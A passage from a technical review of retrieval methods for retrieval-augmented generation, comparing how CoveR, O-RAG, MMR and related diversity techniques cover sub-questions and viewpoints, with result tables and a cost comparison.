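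Ju and colleagues tested CoveR on requests for reports and on two sets of news topics. They measured the share of listed facts or sub-questions that the top ten documents covered. All rows except the last show results with the same small embedding model.

| Average share covered, k = 10 | Report requests (19) | News, DUC04 (50) | News, Multi-News (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.4% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
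| Ordinary training, with MMR | 55.4% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| Ordinary training, searching with generated sub-questions | 58.2% | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary training, searching with the true sub-questions | 65.6% | 76.6% | 67.9% |
| CoveR | 66.9% | 62.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-Embed, a larger model without coverage training | 69.5% | 66.4% | 60.9% |

CoveR gained 4 to 12 points over the same model with ordinary training, while MMR made almost no difference. A model with about 50 times as many parameters did slightly better than CoveR without any training for coverage. The row for the true sub-questions shows, as Song and colleagues' experiment did, how much a search can gain when its queries name the right aspects, but those sub-questions came from the test's own answer key, so the method can't be used in practice. Generated sub-questions achieved much less, and lowered coverage on both news sets.

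None of these tests used contested questions. *CoverageBench*, by Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), combines the same three collections with four others into a general test of coverage, and none of the seven is built on debate questions. CoveR would probably favor pages that set out several sides of a dispute, because they answer more sub-questions. But it scores each document separately, so two overviews that leave out the same side could both rank near the top.

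### Labeling opinions before indexing

O-RAG, which Agrawal and colleagues built to support their case for proportional representation, changes the index instead of the search. A language model identifies the topics on which each document expresses an opinion and records whether each opinion is positive or negative, how strong it is and which emotions it shows. For the seller forums, it also recorded the author's revenue band, experience and region. The software then stores a separate copy of the document for each topic, with the matching labels added to the text. The retriever searches these copies in the usual way, with no step that aims for a proportional result.

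The trial covered 48 questions about more than 10,000 forum documents and 57 questions about reviews of three hotels. It compared O-RAG with an ordinary index of the same content, retrieving 20 documents from each. It measured the Wasserstein distance between the sentiment of the retrieved documents and that of the whole corpus, with sentiment scored from −30 to +30.

| Collection | Distance, ordinary index | Distance, O-RAG | Change |
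|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | −18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | −40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | −24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | −48% |

Agrawal and colleagues report statistical significance for the forums at depths of 10, 40 and 60 documents, but the table gives results at 20. They also chose topics on which opinion was mixed, which they acknowledge may overstate the gains.

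Five colleagues of the researchers compared the forum answers without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred O-RAG's in 79.2% of the 48 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The trial didn't test whether the answers gave readers an accurate idea of how opinion was divided.

On the forums, O-RAG represented a narrower range of authors than the ordinary index. Its retrieved documents covered 68.1% of the revenue bands on average, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary index, and 75.6% of experience levels, compared with 81.2%. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the ordinary index returned many off-topic documents, which happened to come from a wider range of sellers. Among documents that mentioned the topic, O-RAG covered more revenue bands and experience levels. This explanation is reasonable, but only 35.4% of O-RAG's results mentioned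 the topic, compared with 24.8% for the ordinary index.

The opinion labels may not be the main cause of the improvement, since much of it seems to come from storing each topic separately. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labeling, splitting the documents by topic without adding the labels gave a wider spread of sentiment than the full system (13.1 compared with 11.6). With Mistral Large, the full system gave the wider spread (8.1 compared with 7.4). The trial dealt with opinions about fees and hotel rooms, and sentiment is a poor substitute for a list of viewpoints in a public dispute.

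### When diversity displaces relevant passages

In *Finding the Right Balance* (October 2026), Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues tried to explain why some trials of diversity methods report gains and others find none. They varied how repetitive the candidate passages were, partly by adding near-duplicates, and compared the ordinary ranking with MMR and similar methods. Their main benchmark was HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each need evidence from two Wikipedia articles. When the candidates had little repetition, the common diversity methods lowered both relevance and coverage of the evidence in nearly every case. These methods helped once near-duplicates filled the top of the ordinary ranking.

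One question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The ordinary ranking found the first, then filled the other four places with the honors lists for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR, with λ at 0.5, replaced those lists with articles on Edward VII and three people who had little to do with the question. Neither method found "George V". A milder method, which penalizes a passage only if it is similar to another passage that is closer to the question, ranked "George V" fifth.

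Brouillette and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where diversity is a means to a better answer. They note that diversity methods improve the score by design if an evaluation rewards diversity for its own sake. Even on contested questions, MRecall rewards finding each listed viewpoint rather than diversity itself, and a method that spreads out embeddings can still miss viewpoints, as one did on Duan and colleagues' question about voting.

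The BERDS results agree with the finding in one respect, since MMR lowered precision in all eight combinations of corpus and retriever. But losing a relevant passage may matter less on a contested question. A HotpotQA question requires two particular articles, while many passages in a large web corpus may support the same viewpoint. If a question has only two sides, two of five retrieved passages can be enough to cover both. With Contriever on Wikipedia, MMR reduced precision from 30.9% to 27.9% but still raised coverage by about a point. The web also contains many near-duplicates, such as news stories republished by several outlets, so diversity probably helps more often there than in HotpotQA.

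Brouillette and colleagues propose a rule for when to diversify search results. The system estimates how many effectively distinct documents the top k contains, and diversifies only if the question needs more pieces of evidence than that. The rule worked well across their factual datasets, but it could easily fail on a contested question. Five different arguments that ChatGPT is harmful might count as five distinct documents. Since a two-sided question needs only two, the system would leave the ranking unchanged, with one side missing. The rule also depends on the number of viewpoints, which would be unknown for a new question.

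### Cost compared with retrieving more

Some methods add work to every question, while others require a lot of work beforehand and then little for each question.

| Method | Work before any question | Extra work for each question | Trial on contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving more passages | None | A longer prompt | Yes |
| MMR | None | Comparing candidate passages with one another | Yes |
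| Query expansion | None | A model call and several searches | Yes |
| Set selection | None | Comparing sets of passages | No |
| Several embeddings | Training the retriever | Two or five searches in the trial | No |
| DIVERGE | None | A search and several model calls for each additional answer | In part |
| CoveR | 24 million judgments and training | None | No |
| O-RAG | A model reads and labels every document | None | No, only opinions on fees and hotels |

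Going from five to ten BERDS passages adds 500 words to the prompt and needs no second search. Query expansion requires GPT-4 to write several answers of about 44 words and the retriever to search with each. On Sphere, it raised coverage about a fifth as much as the extra passages did. MMR's running time hardly matters when there are only 100 candidates. Brouillette and colleagues' reranker, which also compares the candidates with one another, took about a quarter of a millisecond to process 100. Speed becomes a concern if the system compares passages across a whole corpus. To choose 100 passages from two million, Lu and Sidiropoulos's method took 40 to 180 milliseconds and MMR took more than 850.

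DIVERGE cost 17.5 cents for ten answers, compared with 7.4 cents for ordinary RAG. Both took about half an hour, mostly because of the web searches, which ran one at a time. The single prompt for ten candidates cost about one cent and took 38 seconds.

Retrieving more passages helps less as the list grows, because later passages add less coverage and irrelevant ones can make a model's answer worse. Choosing passages well then matters more, and a retriever like CoveR can improve the selection without adding computation to each search. O-RAG also adds no computation during the search, but it needs a model to label every document beforehand. For Sphere, that would mean reading 134 million documents, and a system that searches the live web could not label the pages in advance.
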